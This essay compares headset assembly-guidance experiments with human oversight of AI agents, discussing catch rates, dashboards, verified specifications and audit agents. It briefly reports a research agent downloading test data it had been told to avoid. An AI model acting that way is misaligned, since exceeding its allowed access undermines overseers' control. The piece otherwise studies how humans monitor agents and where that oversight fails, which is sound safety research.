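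People in headset experiments also encounter errors often, while someone overseeing an agent may see hundreds of harmless actions before a harmful one. Passi and Singh argue, though they didn't measure it, that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent. This fits the drone experiment, in which people noticed fewer unexpected targets when the cues were always right.

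The amount to check can be large even for a simple question. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to identify the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Many companies avoid this problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 68 percent of 86 agent systems in use ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A display that presents one step at a time might work for ten steps, but it is unlikely to work for an agent that runs for hours.

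A worker who doubts her display can look at the bench, while an overseer often depends partly on what the agent reports. Sometimes the overseer can do better by checking the agent's output against something he knows independently. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong. A person who sees a drawn robot arm pass through a real block can spot the error in the same way, from what she already knows.

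The plot couldn't reveal every error, though. Python starts counting at 0 and MATLAB starts at 1, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

How much harm a missed error does depends on whether someone can undo it. Anthropic grades harm by agents on a scale from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Saved copies can make more mistakes reversible. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent whose work the system saves at every step. When they found that the agent had downloaded test data it had been told to avoid, they restored an earlier state and restarted with tighter restrictions. Saved copies help only if someone notices the mistake,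 and they can't reverse a leak.

There is little evidence on how well one person can oversee several agents. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that shows each running agent as a worker in a pixel-art office, but participants in its user study examined one recorded run at a time. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) proposes highlighting that adapts to a person overseeing a fleet of delivery drones, but the researchers have not yet tested it with people.

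*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which one scientist guided a team of specialised agents through more than 50 hours of X-ray experiments. Between 59 and 68 percent of the error corrections involved more than one member of the team, counting the scientist. The scientist was therefore not the only check on errors, and the result doesn't show how many agents a person could oversee alone.

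### Knowledge, observation, control and intervention

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components:

- knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, and how it tends to fail;
- observation of its work, including the steps and assumptions behind the result;
- control over what it does, for example by limiting which files it can open;
- intervention early enough to deal with a failure.

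They argue that people can't intervene effectively without the other three. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

Headset experiments mostly test ways of helping people observe. An overlay shows a worker where to look, the instruction gives her the knowledge she needs for that step, and she carries out the step herself. If a designer copies only the highlighting, the overseer will find the relevant line sooner but will still need the knowledge to judge whether it is right.

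According to Passi and Singh, the agent systems they have observed mostly emphasise intervention and sometimes control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Passi and Singh don't measure how much each component increases the share of errors caught, so their framework is better for finding gaps in a design than for predicting results.

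### Five headset findings

| Headset finding | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People make fewer errors | Not transferable | The overlay shows an answer that someone has already worked out. An overseer has to judge an answer that may be wrong. |
| People find the relevant item faster | Supported by agent studies | People found facts in agents' records 38 percent faster with Zhao and colleagues' dashboard. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people caught errors 15 percent faster with highlighted evidence. |
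| People follow wrong cues | Supported by agent studies | People approved nearly half of an agent's wrong answers, and highlighted evidence made them more confident when they did. |
| People do worse later without the device | Plausible but untested | Users of agents say their skills are fading, but these studies didn't measure skill before and after a period of use. |
| People overlook what the display doesn't mark | Plausible but untested | Supervisors say they looked only where the agent went. The agent studies didn't compare how many unmarked faults people miss with and without highlights. |

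Faster searching carries over best because the worker and the overseer both have to find one relevant thing among many. In Zhao and colleagues' study, eight people answered questions about recorded runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question and were 93 percent accurate with the dashboard, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with an existing tool. But the answers were all in the record, and nobody had to decide whether the agent had done its work properly, so the 93 percent doesn't measure how often people would catch an agent's mistakes.

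Some displays may also help people judge an agent's work, as Wu and colleagues' graph seemed to do when a step was missing or misdirected. But that doesn't justify expecting any display that highlights things to reduce errors as a headset does.

The agent studies confirm that people accept wrong information from a machine, but they don't show that a prominent cue makes this much worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested highlights that made people more confident in their mistakes but did not make the mistakes more common. Wrong arrows did much more harm in the visual search experiments.

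The size of an error probably matters too, as it does with a misplaced overlay. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts detected 29 percent of the ratings that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off.

It is uncertain whether even headsets cause a loss of skill. Workers in the factory trial were slower without the glasses, but several other experiments found no loss. For agents, the evidence is mostly self-reported. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their coding experiment, and one said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links long use of AI with weaker critical thinking and fading professional skills. None of this evidence measures how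 many of an agent's errors a person would catch after a year of delegating work to it. If the loss is real, it could do more harm than a worker forgetting the order of the parts, because an overseer needs her skill while the agent is running as well as when it is unavailable.

Attention can also narrow without any highlighting. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that people often checked the parts of an answer where they could easily tell right from wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Highlights might correct this by drawing attention to the harder parts. They might also narrow attention, as the agent did in the experiment by Tang, Chen and colleagues, where some supervisors looked only at the product the agent had selected.

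Even the two supported findings come from short experiments. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that it no longer reflects practice. The study of Zhao's dashboard had 8 participants and the study of highlighted evidence had 12, so the exact percentages could easily change in larger studies.

### Why 82 percent and 13.6 percent don't compare

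Suppose workers make 10 errors in 100 steps with ordinary instructions. An 82 percent cut, as in the Duplo experiment, leaves 1.8 errors. Now suppose agents propose 1,000 dangerous commands and overseers catch 13.6 percent of them, as Anthropic's testers did. The overseers stop 136 and let 864 through.

The 82 percent and 13.6 percent figures measure different things, so they don't show that headsets work six times as well as human oversight. The 82 percent is a reduction in errors, found by comparing people who had different instructions. The 13.6 percent is the share of existing faults that people found with one kind of prompt. There was no second display to compare it with, so it doesn't show how much a better prompt would help.

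A comparable figure for an oversight display would be the reduction in faults that get through. If people catch a share *c* of the faults with the old display, and a new display reduces the number that get through by a share *r*, the new catch rate is

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*).

With *c* at 13.6 percent and *r* at 82 percent, the new catch rate is 84.4 percent. To match the headset's result, a new prompt would have to help people catch 844 of the 1,000 commands instead of 136. If it more than doubled the catch rate, to 30 percent, 700 commands would still get through, only 19 percent fewer than the original 864.

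Two differences would remain even then. Most of the reduction in errors in the Duplo experiment came from errors that followed from earlier ones, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command. A reviewer can also catch 100 percent of dangerous commands by rejecting everything, but then the agent gets nothing done. Oversight results therefore need to include a false alarm rate, unlike assembly results, where the worker has to finish the model.

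### A specification that the agent didn't write

Overlays work because someone has already determined the right answer and the display shows it next to the work. The best case for transfer is that a designer could give an overseer something similar by showing her a specification, a list of requirements the finished work must meet. Someone other than the agent would have to write and verify the specification. The display would also need evidence from outside the agent's own account of its work, such as test results.

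For the billing function that ignored refunds, the specification would include a $40 charge with a $40 refund, and the display would show the correct total of $0 beside the $40 that the code produced. The reviewer wouldn't have to invent this test, a step at which many people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should highlight untested requirements.

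Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed their reviewers a specification that lacked this independence, because its check marks repeated what the agent had recorded. So the fact that it did not raise the catch rate is weak evidence that a verified specification would not raise it either.

An experiment by Queen and colleagues comes closer. They generated a research paper from an agent's work and planted errors in it that contradicted the code or the agent's logs. Eight people each had an hour to look for errors. Four had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved records of the run and an audit agent, a separate AI agent that could search those records and answer questions about them.

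The four people without the audit agent found one planted error in total, an average of 0.25 each, while the four with it found an average of 3.5. The two groups reported about the same number of findings that matched no planted error (19 of 33 with the audit agent and 20 of 21 without it). Some of these may have been real faults and others false alarms. With only four people per group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the records and how much from having an AI system search them.

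A related test without human reviewers suggests that the records matter a great deal. An AI auditor had to pick out the 25 altered claims in a list of 50. It scored 0.97 with the records and 0.27 without them, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed errors and false alarms.

In both tests, however, the team had altered the claims and left the records intact, so the reviewers could check a doubtful text against a reliable reference, much as a worker checks a part against a verified drawing. If the agent had chosen a bad method and reported it honestly, the paper would have matched the records. Someone would have had to recognise that the method was bad, as the biologists did with the single fly.

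Specifications can be wrong too. *AuXSpec* (2026) looks at formal specifications, which state in code what a program's result must satisfy. Human review and mathematical proof together found specification errors in 14 of 300 test problems. Only 3 of the 14 were found by both methods, and either method alone would have missed some. Updating a specification can also introduce errors. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 edits to a specification against the program it described and found that five had introduced incorrect claims.

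Using more AI systems to check the specification may help less than it seems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that shared so many errors that it was worth only about two independent votes. Human experts miss errors too. The same paper cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a manuscript. It also reports that agents reviewing 72 student research projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. This suggests using software to check the technical requirements and saving people's time for judging whether the specification requires the right thing.

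Sometimes nobody can write the full specification in advance. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' aquarium task, the ticket price varied by day. Three people noticed this. One wanted to use the average price, one the highest, and one only weekend prices. All three are reasonable readings of the original request.

Writing a specification that settles every such choice can mean doing much of the agent's work. The biologists Passi and Singh describe argued about this when deciding how much of the scientific method to put in an agent's instructions. Their supervisor worried that very detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into the task. The problem is smaller when a requirement is much shorter than the work it checks. For example, it takes one line to state that a full refund should bring the total to zero, but many lines to write the billing program. An independent specification is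 therefore most promising for results that are hard to produce but easy to check, and least promising for open-ended research.

Researchers could test the transfer directly by giving one group of overseers the agent's own checklist and another group a verified specification with the same layout. They would plant some faults that the specification covers and some that it omits, among plenty of correct work. If the headset's main benefit carries over, the group with the verified specification should catch more of the covered faults without rejecting more correct work. If the narrowing of attention also carries over, that group should miss more of the faults the specification omits.
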